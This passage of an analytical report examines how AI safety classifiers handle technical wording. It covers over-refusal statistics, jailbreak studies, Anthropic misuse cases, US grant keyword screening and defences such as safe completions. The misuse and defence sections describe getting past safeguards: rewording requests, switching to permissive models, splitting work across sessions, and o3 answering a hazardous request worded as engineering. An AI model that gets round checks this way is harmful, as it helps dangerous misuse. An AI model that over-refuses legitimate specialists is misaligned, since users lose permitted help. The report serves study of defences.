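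Every model received the same prompt, so its wording cannot explain why Opus 5 answered and Opus 5.5 did not. According to a notice shown to the user, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. This is only one prompt, and the researchers did not try a version in everyday language, so it is unclear from this example whether the technical terms triggered the safeguard.

They also report that an earlier version of Claude Opus refused to answer "what is a *k*-mer?" in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A *k*-mer is a sequence of *k* letters within a longer DNA sequence, and the term is basic vocabulary in genome analysis. If the safeguard had blocked subjects only according to how dangerous they were, we would expect the reverse. It may have had too little information about the term to classify it as harmless and tended to block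 unfamiliar biology, like a version of the toy filter with a positive bias. But the researchers describe its behaviour as erratic even within one release, so a single refusal is weak evidence for any particular cause.

Some refusals of specialists are intentional. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would affect many legitimate users. When the biology classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced these transfers by about 85% in the company's own tests. The update mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

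Specialist vocabulary is likely to be a disadvantage with this kind of classifier, because it makes a message easier to recognise as coming from a restricted field. A virologist who uses the profession's ordinary terms may trigger it more often than a patient who asks about the same infection in everyday words. This is a prediction based on the classifier's purpose, since Anthropic did not publish a comparison of technical and plain wording. The 85% figure covers all switches, so it does not show what share of the remaining ones are mistakes or how many harmful requests the updated classifier misses.

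Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest safeguards block 60% fewer harmless computer security requests than before. Part of this improvement comes from a rule change, because Anthropic now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. A classifier can therefore make fewer mistakes with defenders' requests without getting better at interpreting their language.

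### Jailbreaks in ordinary conversations

Few, if any, people in the records of refused specialists were trying to get past a safeguard. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) studied such attempts using about 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Most came from general chatbot users. Some came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, and others from exercises at the DEF CON hacker conference, where participants tested models for weaknesses.

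The researchers identified jailbreaks with automated toxicity scores, like those in Ge and colleagues' study. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's text and the model's scored above 0.5 out of 1, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's text did. They treated all other conversations as normal. This gave 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks. To keep the largest collections from dominating, they took up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each collection, for a total of 103,981.

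Creo and colleagues compared the three types on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty and how predictable the text was to a small language model. For each comparison they calculated Cliff's delta. This pairs every value in the first group with every value in the second, and equals the share of pairs in which the first value is higher minus the share in which the second is higher. Delta is 0 if neither group tends to have higher values, and 1 or −1 if every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.20 for length means that texts from the first group are longer in 60% of pairs and shorter in 40%. They treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

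The mean over all 36 comparisons was 0.016 and the standard deviation was 0.085, so most of the differences must have been small. Only three passed the threshold, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Length had a delta of 0.20, variety of vocabulary −0.18 and a measure based on data compression −0.16. Successful jailbreaks therefore seem to have been somewhat longer and more repetitive. All three results may reflect a single difference, because longer texts repeat more words.

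Several of the measures should respond to technical prose, because rare terms make text less predictable and usually split into more tokens, and specialist writing is generally harder to read. None of these measures differed more than negligibly, and Creo and colleagues conclude that users do not naturally create jailbreaks much more complex than their ordinary messages. If many of the jailbreaks they identified had relied on dense jargon, some difference should have appeared. A single technical substitute would be much harder to detect, since replacing one word in a long message hardly changes its average complexity.

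But the toxicity scores leave out the jailbreaks that matter most here, because a conversation can count as a jailbreak only if the user's own text is toxic. A polite request in technical language is therefore classed as normal, even if it obtains dangerous instructions. The researchers mostly used Detoxify, along with OpenAI's annotations for one collection, and both tools did very badly on the specialist prompts in Choi and colleagues' test. The scores can also miss harmful replies. A threshold of 0.5 would have missed the biased but polite replies in Ge and colleagues' experiment.

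The scores can also overcount jailbreaks. If a user asks for a crude insult and gets one, the conversation may count as a successful jailbreak even though no safeguard was meant to prevent the insult. Creo and colleagues chose to ignore intent because it is hard to measure in such records. Their result is good evidence that people who get toxic replies write much as other people do, but we can learn very little from it about harmful requests in neutral technical prose.

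The researchers also found that replies in one collection became less toxic in June 2023 (delta of −0.217) and mostly stayed that way, while the toxicity and complexity of users' messages hardly changed. They attribute the drop to updates to the models behind the chatbot. They also warn that researchers might develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that ordinary users could then copy, so records of past use may not predict future use.

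### Technical wording in documented misuse

By investigating, developers can find harmful requests that a toxicity score would miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases involving biology. The company chose them because they were notable rather than typical. It does not claim that the scientists involved meant harm, so "misuse" here includes research that could be dangerous whatever its purpose.

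In the first case, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The users reached Claude through another company's platform, whose developer later added a way for more permissive models to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this feature, which the developer had presented as a remedy for over-refusal. Claude also helped edit later documents from the same research, which described the modifications to the virus in less alarming terms.

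Of the five cases, those later documents come closest to showing that a change of terminology got past a safeguard. But Anthropic did not publish a test of the same material in its original terms, and asking for help with editing is different from asking for help with a research plan. The main way around the safeguard was to use a different model. In the second case, too, the researcher relied on a weaker safeguard, exchanging thousands of messages with older or smaller Claude models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided only limited help.

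In the third case, Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour, and the classifier did not block it. The application's stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. In the fourth and fifth cases, researchers worked on toxins, largely with medical aims, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, whereas this research concerned new compounds. Plainly worded requests for the same work might therefore have passed too.

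The fifth researcher also told Claude to describe some of the biological agents vaguely in progress reports, which is nearly the opposite of using precise technical terms. The aim may have been to keep information from the reports' readers rather than to get past the classifier.

Users in other cases also hid what they were doing by leaving out context. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons concealed the purpose of its software and divided the work between many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them. A buyer working for Russian defence customers sent requests for price quotes and supplier information that each looked mundane. Because these cases depended on missing context, a classifier that recognized every technical term could still have missed them.

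Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably tell a user's intent from highly technical text about research with both beneficial and dangerous uses, and argues that classifiers therefore need to be combined with information about users and their institutions. This fits the explanation that whether a request is acceptable can depend on who sends it, although Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it runs access programmes of this kind. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so a safeguard that blocked specialist biology from these institutions would mostly have stopped legitimate work.

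## Keyword screening of human writing: the case of climate research

Chatbot records rarely contain the same request in two wordings, but records of US research grants come closer. Since early 2025, federal agencies have searched grants for words about climate change, diversity and other subjects that the Trump administration opposes. Many scientists have responded by describing similar work in different words, and the agencies publish the titles and abstracts of the grants they award. Researchers can therefore treat the searches as a natural experiment, an event they did not arrange but can study much like an experiment. The experiment is imperfect because the administration also cut research funding.

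### The Agriculture Department's list

In March 2025, an administrator at the Agricultural Research Service, the Agriculture Department's research division, emailed colleagues a list of more than 100 words and phrases. According to Barn Raiser's *Clean water, equity, microplastics and other words banned in leaked USDA memo* (2025), she told them not to submit agreements that contained "these terms or similar terms". Grist, a nonprofit news outlet, reported in 2026 that about a third of the list directly concerned climate change. The rest covered subjects such as pollution, water, energy, housing and diversity.

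Many of the entries are everyday phrases, such as "clean water", but others are technical, such as "photovoltaic", which describes devices that turn light into electricity, and "pyrolysis", the breakdown of material by heat without oxygen. A scientist who replaced "solar power" with "photovoltaic" would still have used a listed term. The published versions of the list omit both the technical term "radiative forcing" and the everyday phrase "extreme weather". A word list catches only the terms its compilers thought of, whether technical or everyday.

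The instruction about "similar terms" required human judgement as well as a word list. A computer can search for "global warming", but someone has to decide whether "elevated temperatures" is similar enough to count. Staff could therefore apply the rule strictly or leniently.

### How researchers reworded their work

Ethan Roberts, a union president at one of the service's laboratories in Illinois, told Grist that his union decided to try to publish without using the listed terms. Across the agency, "climate change" became "elevated temperatures", "soil health" or "extreme weather". None of these is a true synonym; soil health, for example, matters to farmers whether or not the climate is changing.

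Roberts also described rewording whole sentences. A scientist who studies weather and soybean disease can write that a disease behaves in a certain way under certain conditions, instead of writing that the conditions cause the behaviour. The experiments may stay the same, but the proposal is now about the disease rather than the climate.

Trent Ford, the state climatologist for Illinois, told Grist that he uses "weather extremes" and "weather variability" in grant proposals. He said that proposals "obviously" about the effects of climate change had gone through without trouble as long as they left out the phrase "climate change". He still uses the phrase when he thinks it is necessary or when a reviewer would easily notice its absence. His account is good evidence that rewording sometimes works, but it doesn't show how often, because he did not count the reworded proposals that failed and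 nobody submitted the same proposals with the phrase left in.

In another case, reviewers asked Ford's team to change the wording. In late 2024, the team applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, and included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers. Ford says the NSF required such language at the time. By the time a program manager reviewed the proposal, Trump was in office. The NSF liked the project but asked the team to remove the line and confirm that it would talk to "all American farmers". It approved the revised proposal in April 2025.

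Scientists used similar tactics before 2025. Austin Becker, who studies ports at the University of Rhode Island, replaced "climate" with "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and has used it ever since. NPR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts* (2017) gives two older examples. Early researchers on human sexuality wrote about "fertility-related behavior", and some stem cell researchers during George W. Bush's presidency wrote about "therapeutic cloning". Both phrases sound more technical than the words they replaced. Most of the climate substitutes are ordinary English but seem to have served the same purpose.

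### Counting the grants

Grist counted 889 NSF grants in 2023 whose titles or abstracts mentioned "climate change", and 148 in 2025. It called this a 77% fall, but the correct figure is 83%. Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* republished the same numbers.

Grist does not explain the discrepancy. Its charts use other baselines. One shows changes since 2021, and another shows changes from each term's peak between 2021 and 2024. The peak baseline cannot explain the 77% fall if the chart shows numbers of grants, because a peak of 889 or more would make the fall at least 83%. The 2021 baseline could explain it if about 640 grants mentioned the phrase that year.

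Grist may also have compared shares of all NSF awards rather than numbers of awards. Ross (2026), in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*, counts about 8,650 awards in 2025, the fewest since 1985. The Association of American Universities (AAU), using figures from the same project, Grant Witness, gives an average of about 11,380 awards a year for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. The table uses this average as a stand-in for the 2023 total.

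| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants mentioning "climate change" | 889 | 148 | −83% |
| All NSF awards | about 11,380 | about 8,650 | −24% |
| Share mentioning "climate change" | 7.8% | 1.7% | −78% |

The fall in the share is close to Grist's figure, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A different total for 2023 would change the result slightly.

Part of the fall comes from the NSF making fewer awards. If the same share of awards had mentioned the phrase in 2025 as in 2023, about 676 would have done so. The smaller total accounts for about 213 of the 741 missing mentions, or 29%. The other 528 could be missing because the NSF turned down more climate proposals, or because scientists submitted fewer of them or described the same research differently.

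A rise in substitute phrases would suggest rewording. *Climate scientists are having to speak in code to get funding* (Center for Western Priorities, 2026) reports Grist's finding that use of "extreme weather" rose 69%. For that increase to replace all 528 mentions, about 765 grants would have had to use the phrase beforehand, making it almost as common as "climate change" was in 2023, which seems unlikely. The 69% may also cover a different period, because Grist's chart for "extreme weather" uses 2021 as its baseline.

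The increase could still understate how much rewording took place. If an abstract already contained both phrases and its writer deleted "climate change", the count for "extreme weather" would not change. Scientists also used other substitutes, such as "soil health", which this count would miss. But some of the grants that mention extreme weather may be for new research on storms or heatwaves. Rewording probably explains part of the fall, but these counts can't establish how much.

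Numbers for 2026 will be even harder to interpret without grant totals. Clare Zhang (2026), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics, wrote in September that the NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants so far that year than in recent years. With so many fewer grants, mentions of almost any phrase would fall, even if applicants didn't change their wording.

### The 2017 count

NPR did a similar count during Trump's first term and found a sharp drop in NSF grants that mentioned "climate change". WBUR, a Boston station that carried the story, put the drop at 40% for 2017. Mentions of "extreme weather" and "environmental change" rose slightly. Four researchers told NPR that they had removed "climate change" from proposals or public summaries, or had advised students who did so.

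Use of the phrase had been declining for years before that. Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, pointed out that NPR's count fell from 783 in 2009 to 520 in 2016, while Barack Obama was president, and that it also fell about 40% between 2010 and 2012. The count may have started high partly because of the extra research money in the 2009 economic stimulus, which Ross identifies as the recent peak in science funding. A 40% drop can therefore happen without a hostile administration, so NPR's count alone doesn't prove self-censorship, and the interviews are better evidence.

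If NPR and Grist counted in roughly the same way, use of the phrase later recovered, since the 889 grants in 2023 exceed even the 2009 figure. Scientists seem to have gone back to the plain term when the pressure eased, although Becker did not.

### Following the same project

A more reliable method is to compare two descriptions of the same project. Jeremy Berg did this for grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*. The report is from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group he advises. The NIH usually funds a project one year at a time, and the title normally stays the same. Berg compared the 2024 and 2025 titles of 777 renewed grants. Some changes corrected typing errors, but others removed specific words. A colleague had told him that the NIH renewed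 one grant only after the researchers changed its title and abstract.

Because these projects continued, a drop in the number of climate or diversity projects cannot explain the missing words. Berg's comparison covers only grants that the NIH renewed, so it cannot show how often researchers refused to change a title and lost their funding. It also concerns medical research, where many of the disputed words are about diversity and few about climate.

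In larger studies, as in Grist's count, a fall in the use of listed words could mean new topics or new wording. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes an analysis of 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants, using a list of words that included "climate change" as well as terms about race and gender. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*, Rasmussen, an analyst critical of the earlier grants, said that applicants might be changing their terms while pursuing the same research. He plans to follow individual scientists to find out.

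### Who or what did the screening

Agencies have confirmed that they searched for keywords, and the best evidence comes from a lawsuit by University of California researchers whose grants the government cancelled. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Ctrl+F*, the NSF told the court that it took its terms from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz and used an internal search tool to choose which grants to cancel. It did not assess grants individually. Higher Ed Dive's *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding* reports that the Defense Department's terms included "climate change", "decarbonization" and "air quality management".

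These statements are about cancelling existing grants, so they don't establish how the NSF screens new proposals, which matter more for the counts above. Ford's experience suggests that program managers read at least some new proposals closely.

An Agriculture Department spokesperson said that career employees had created the list while reviewing active awards, according to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Hirono's office (2025) published. In the leaked version, OR separates many of the terms, as in a search query. Someone may have intended to paste the list into a search tool, but the formatting doesn't show whether anyone did.

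Berg reports that the NIH has confirmed using a computer program to look for terms that are "not aligned with agency priorities". The agency's director, Jayanta Bhattacharya, has denied that a list of banned words exists and said that telling staff to remove words was against his orders. The program could be an ordinary word search, and Berg does not identify it as a language model.

Claims that artificial intelligence chose the grants are weaker. UA.News' *NOAA issued 74% fewer grants in the US* (2026) reports that Rick Spinrad, a former head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, suggested AI algorithms may have flagged terms such as "resilience" and "climate change". This is a guess, reported second-hand. The agencies' statements to the court describe keyword searches. Unless an agency confirms that it used a language model, the grant cases are evidence only about word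 lists and human reviewers.

In *GrantCheck*, Shi, Oztekin and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that their medical school built to help grant applicants revise proposals. The tool searches a document for 238 listed terms, uses a language model to suggest replacements, and withholds any that contain another listed term. Some users found the suggestions unhelpful, such as "midwifery health" for "women's health". That phrase is more specialised and has a much narrower meaning, so a researcher who accepted it would be proposing a different study.

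Shi and colleagues tested the tool on five documents, where it found 16 of 22 listed terms and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o, given the whole documents, found 9 and raised 11 false alarms. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how a general language model may overlook listed terms and flag unlisted ones, whereas a word search applies the list literally.

### False matches

A "false alarm" in that test means a flagged term that isn't on the list. The tool ignores context, so a listed word used in an innocent technical sense still counts as a correct detection. Shi and colleagues designed it this way because they believe the mere presence of some terms can delay a proposal or get it rejected.

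The federal lists contain many words that could cause such errors. "CEC" on the Agriculture Department's list stands for contaminants of environmental concern, but soil scientists also use it for cation exchange capacity, a measure of how well soil holds certain nutrients. "Diversity" can refer to a crop's genes, and "trans" appears in "trans fat". The NSF's terms included "historically", "institutional" and "traumatic", which can appear in proposals on almost any subject.

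Documented errors are harder to find. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the Cruz report had flagged a study of how mint plants evolved, apparently in part because the application used "diversify" about plants. This is a clear false match in the list that the NSF later adopted, but projects in the report did not necessarily lose their grants. The NSF gave the court a list of University of California grants it had cancelled without identifying the term that led to each cancellation, so outsiders cannot easily check for similar errors. The NIH did name the terms in some cases, including a study of gestational diabetes among Asian Americans that was flagged for "health equality", but the phrase probably had its usual meaning there.

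Applicants' suspicions are weaker evidence. Eos' *Graduate Students' NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being "Returned Without Review"* describes students whose applications the NSF rejected as ineligible, although their subjects appeared to qualify. Some who had proposed neuroscience research on rats wondered whether the word "ethanol" was responsible. However, the list that includes "ethanol" belongs to a different agency, the Agriculture Department, and includes it as a fuel. The NSF told applicants by email only that their research was not in an eligible field.

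An anonymous Agriculture Department scientist described a different kind of mistake to Grist. The department had labelled a project on growing plants without soil as climate research, using the letters "CC", to satisfy the Biden administration. The Trump administration then used that surface cue to eliminate projects, including this one, which the scientist said had little to do with climate change.

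### Social media and Chinese chatbots

Social media users also change their wording to get past filters, but often by altering the spelling. Some TikTok users write "le$bian", which the app's text-to-speech voice has read aloud as "le dollar bean". Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) measured this kind of change in 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram restricted certain tags, users adopted misspelled versions, which became more complex over time. Disguised spellings did not help in Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's tests of language models.

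*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee, calls for providers to use classifiers and keep a keyword library, generally with at least 10,000 entries. Providers should also test their models on questions they ought to refuse and questions they ought to answer. A model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A provider that blocked every message on a sensitive subject would probably fail the second test, so a large keyword library is not enough to meet the standard.

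### What carries over to language models

The grant cases apply most directly to chatbots that use word lists. An ordinary paraphrase is enough to get past such a list, as with the ski resort's. A longer list would catch more substitutes but also produce more false matches.

Human reviewers are a poor model for safety classifiers and refusal training, because a reviewer who approved a reworded proposal may have known exactly what it was about. Ford thought the subject of some successful proposals was obvious. Some officials were helping the research survive a later check by someone else. In 2017, some scientists told NPR that NSF program officers had encouraged them to leave "climate change" out of public summaries after approving the research. Energy Department officials made similar requests to at least two research teams that had already won grants, according to Scientific American's *U.S.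 Energy Agency Asked Scientists to Scrub References to Climate Change*. One of the scientists thought the officials were worried that the project would lose its funding if someone noticed the phrase.

This loosely resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. But the causes differ, because a program officer may want the research to continue and understand that the wording is a political risk.

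Reviewers also have information that a chatbot usually lacks. A grant proposal normally includes the applicants' names, employers and past publications, so Ford could hardly hide from an informed reviewer that he studies the climate. A chatbot may have only the message, so rewording can conceal more from it. A chatbot user who is refused can also try another version within seconds, whereas Ford's team waited months for a decision.

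## Tests of defences: what closes the gap and what it costs

Developers can try to stop reworded requests in many ways, such as adding terms to a word list or checking who the user is. A stricter safeguard often refuses more harmless requests, takes more computing time or gives legitimate users less complete answers. Tests need to measure these drawbacks as well as the benefit to show whether the safeguard is worthwhile.

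### Longer word lists

If customers get past the ski resort's word list by writing "radiative forcing", the resort can add that phrase. Adding a substitute closes that one gap completely, whether or not the substitute is technical, but it causes problems when the word also has ordinary uses.

Suppose customers also ask about the climate using the word "temperatures". In one year, to use invented numbers, the word appears in 50 unwanted messages about the climate and 2,000 legitimate ones about the weather on the slopes. If the resort blocks every message containing the word, the filter's precision (the share of blocked messages that the resort wanted to block) is 50 / 2,050, or 2.4%. The resort blocks 40 legitimate messages for every unwanted one.

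The benefit may be smaller because entries overlap. If 30 of the 50 unwanted messages also contain "climate change", the list already blocks them. The new entry then stops only 20 more unwanted messages, and its precision is 20 / 2,020, or 1.0%. A longer phrase such as "rising temperatures" would block fewer legitimate messages but also miss more unwanted ones.

Blocking a technical term can have much higher precision. Hardly anyone would mention radiative forcing to a ski resort except to raise the topic the filter is meant to block, so nearly every block would be correct. On a university website, the same entry would block ordinary coursework questions. Precision depends on who uses the service. A list that suits the general public may be useless for specialists, such as network defenders who use "exploit" and "payload" in their daily work.

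### Measuring over-refusal with XSTest

Many studies measure over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones containing words that often appear in harmful requests. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, XSTest contrasts the two groups to test whether a system responds to intent or just to keywords. A model that refuses every prompt with an alarming word will do well on the unsafe prompts but badly on the harmless ones.

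*XSTest* (2023), which introduced the set, attributes excessive refusals mainly to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model has learned to react to certain words instead of the whole prompt. This is the surface-cue explanation. The Llama 2 models tested in the paper refused more harmless prompts than Mistral models a tenth of their size, so a larger model does not necessarily rely less on such words. The paper suggests training on contrasting examples as one remedy.

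*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several defences and found more over-refusal on XSTest than on 1,000 ordinary harmless queries. Rule-based checks were the most prone to over-refusal. The paper's example is a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model predicts poorly. Rare technical terms make text harder to predict, so such a filter would probably block some specialist prose. The study describes XSTest as having 200 safe prompts instead of 250, so its rates may not be comparable with those in other studies.

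XSTest barely tests specialist language. Most of its harmless prompts are everyday questions that contain an alarming word, so a safeguard that handles them well may still refuse a chemist's harmless technical questions.

### Broader training data

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety for Whom?* that the choice of training examples can greatly affect over-refusal. They wanted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They first trained it on about 40,000 prompts, all of which it should refuse. Its refusal rate on new prompts of this kind rose from 9% to 85%. On three general tests of harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies fell from 26% to 0.14%.

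But the model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before training. A model that refuses most requests will give few unsafe replies, whether or not it can recognise harm. The 0.14% is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The researchers tried three ways to reduce over-refusal. One was to add about 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts when those answers came from an existing collection, and 5.2% when the researchers replaced them with the model's own answers, which a classifier had confirmed were not refusals. With another version of the refusal examples, the same replacement lowered the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%. Unsafe replies increased modestly.

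The replacement answers came from a different source and had also passed a check, so it's unclear from this experiment which change mattered. Repeating similar training runs with a different random seed changed over-refusal by up to 8 percentage points. The first drop, of 10 points, is only slightly larger than that. The second, of about 21 points, is more convincing.

Another method added 11,955 harmless prompts that look dangerous, including figures of speech, words with two meanings, and legal and military jargon. Over-refusal fell, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of safety. According to the main text, unsafe replies also became rarer than with refusal examples alone, but according to a chart caption, they rose from near zero. The paper does not report separate results for jargon.

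The third method used pairs of prompts on the same subject, one asking for facts and the other for something like propaganda. Adding about 5,000 of the factual prompts and their answers to the training data cut refusals of new factual prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful prompts paired with them also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they can do. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests like these, of which 10 are harmful. The change would prevent about 285 mistaken refusals and let through an extra 0.4 harmful requests on average. That may be acceptable if the harmful requests are for political slogans, but not if they are for weapons.

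Contrasting examples reduce a model's reliance on surface cues, because a word that appears equally often in harmful and harmless examples doesn't help the model decide when to refuse. To apply this method to technical prose, developers would need both harmful and harmless examples written in it. Otherwise, the model could learn a shortcut like the one Karne found with indirect wording. Such examples could also teach a checker new terms, as the specialist material in Choi and colleagues' test may have done.

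### Reasoning about a written policy

Developers can also train a model to consult a policy before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* summarises OpenAI's version, called *deliberative alignment*. OpenAI first gives a model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, tells it to consult the policy, and records its reasoning and answer. Another model helps to remove examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples without the policy text, so the model learns to recall the policy by itself.

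In principle, this makes the model less dependent on wording, because it has to compare the request with a rule. But in an example from the same paper, OpenAI's o3 model, which had this training, received two requests for the same hazardous technical information. It refused the blunter one and fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem. In the published excerpts of its reasoning, o3 mentions the policy only for the blunter request.

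This is a single example, and the excerpts leave out part of the reasoning. But it suggests that a surface cue can affect whether a model's reasoning includes the policy at all. If so, longer reasoning will not help with a technical request unless something prompts the model to include safety in that reasoning.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

In response, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with *safe completions*, which reward a model for giving as much help as the safety policy allows. The model learns three kinds of reply: a direct answer to a harmless request, a general answer without practical details when the policy restricts the subject, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the last stage of training, its reward is *h* × *s*, where *h* is a helpfulness score and *s* is a safety score, both between 0 and 1.

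The school's chatbot can illustrate this with invented scores, if "safety" here means not doing a pupil's homework.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hint | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The hint receives the highest reward whether the request uses plain or professional language. Wording still matters somewhat, because the scores depend partly on the prompt and OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse anyone who states a harmful aim. GPT-5 withheld the practical details even when the request read like an engineering problem.

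OpenAI tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, comparing two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, although it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

Human reviewers also compared the two experimental models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the replies from the model trained with safe completions as safe, compared with 87% from the model trained to refuse. They found the first model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second's in 30%.

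GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. These figures are less informative about the method because GPT-5 is more capable than o3 and differs from it in other ways. In OpenAI's test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, GPT-5 was much safer than o3, but the two experimental models were equally safe, so the improvement may have come mostly from GPT-5's other advantages. Safe completions did make the experimental model's replies more helpful in this test, by about 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 4.

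OpenAI did not test the same requests in both plain and technical wording, apart from the one example. It also did not report how often the models refused harmless prompts. It measured helpfulness instead, which rose slightly on harmless prompts in the controlled comparison. But a reply that only partly addresses the request still scores 3 out of 4 for helpfulness, so a virologist who needs an exact procedure might get a general description that scores well but is no use in the laboratory.

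Safe completions are also vulnerable to determined attackers. Hung and colleagues report that their attack, which used discussions of AI safety research, succeeded on 93% of harmful requests to GPT-5.2, which they describe as using safe completions.

### Guidance for technical conversations

Hung and colleagues tested two defences of their own against the same attack. The first uses gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that classifies text according to a developer's written policy. It returns a verdict, along with guidance to engage with the academic discussion but leave out harmful details. The main model receives this guidance with the conversation. This addresses the association between technical prose and legitimate work, because the main model no longer has to treat the whole conversation as either acceptable or forbidden.

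The second defence is fine-tuning, or further training of the main model. The researchers trained models on replies written with such guidance, so that the models would respond the same way without a separate safeguard.

| Model | No added defence | Policy safeguard | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | Refused every request | 74% |

The figures are attack success rates. On Qwen3-8B, both defences stopped more than a third of the attacks, but most still succeeded. Llama 3 refused every request, harmful or not, once the safeguard added a warning, so the safeguard was useless for that model. Hung and colleagues do not report how often Qwen3-8B refused harmless technical questions with either defence.

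The fine-tuning results may be too optimistic. The researchers built the training data from all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public collection, and also used JailbreakBench for testing, so the models had probably seen versions of the test requests during training.

Fine-tuning hardly changed Qwen3-8B's scores on tests of general ability. Llama 3's scores fell from 75.5% to 72.1% on a test of school maths and from 64.7% to 62.7% on a test of broad knowledge. These are noticeable losses for a 9-point drop in successful attacks.

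### Restating the request in plain words

A safeguard could also translate a technical request into plain language before checking it. In the ski resort's case, a language model might restate "Is radiative forcing shortening the ski season?" as "Is climate change shortening the ski season?" The toy filter described earlier gives the original a score of −1.5 and lets it through. The restated question contains "climate", so it scores 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6, a probability of 0.65, and the filter blocks it.

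Restating the request could help with three of the explanations. It replaces terms the checker does not recognize, restores blunt words that the checker learned to react to, and removes the professional style. It cannot show who is asking. It also works only if the model that restates the request can interpret the term, so a small, cheap model might fail on the same rare words as the checker.

Plain wording might also lead to more refusals of specialists' legitimate questions, because a restated question about a toxin could sound more alarming than the original. In other cases it would prevent mistaken refusals. For example, the model could restate "kill a Python process" as "stop a running program", which has no alarming word for a checker to flag. Developers would have to measure both effects and how often restating a request changes its meaning.

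*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) tests a related method in which the model summarises its intended answer, rather than the request, and checks whether the summary is safe before replying. Because the summary has to state what the user would learn, it may make a disguised request easier to recognise.

The researchers measured how often the model wrote a harmful summary and then judged it safe. This never happened with plainly worded harmful prompts. With three kinds of jailbreak, it happened on 0.32%, 1.28% and 7.99% of prompts, and the average over all four sets was 2.40%.

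These percentages are shares of all prompts, so they can understate how often the check fails. For example, if the model wrote a harmful summary for only 20% of the prompts in the worst case, the check would have missed 7.99 / 20, or about 40%, of the harmful summaries.

### Training classifiers from written rules

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of a classifier's benefits and drawbacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to check messages and replies for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects. A language model without refusal training used the list to write harmless and harmful training examples. The researchers then varied the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and adding known jailbreak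 techniques.

Training classifiers on the same content in many wordings addresses the possibility that they rely on surface cues. Classifiers trained with more kinds of variation were generally better at detecting jailbreaks absent from their training data. When the researchers left out the examples based on permitted subjects, the classifiers caught over 40% fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

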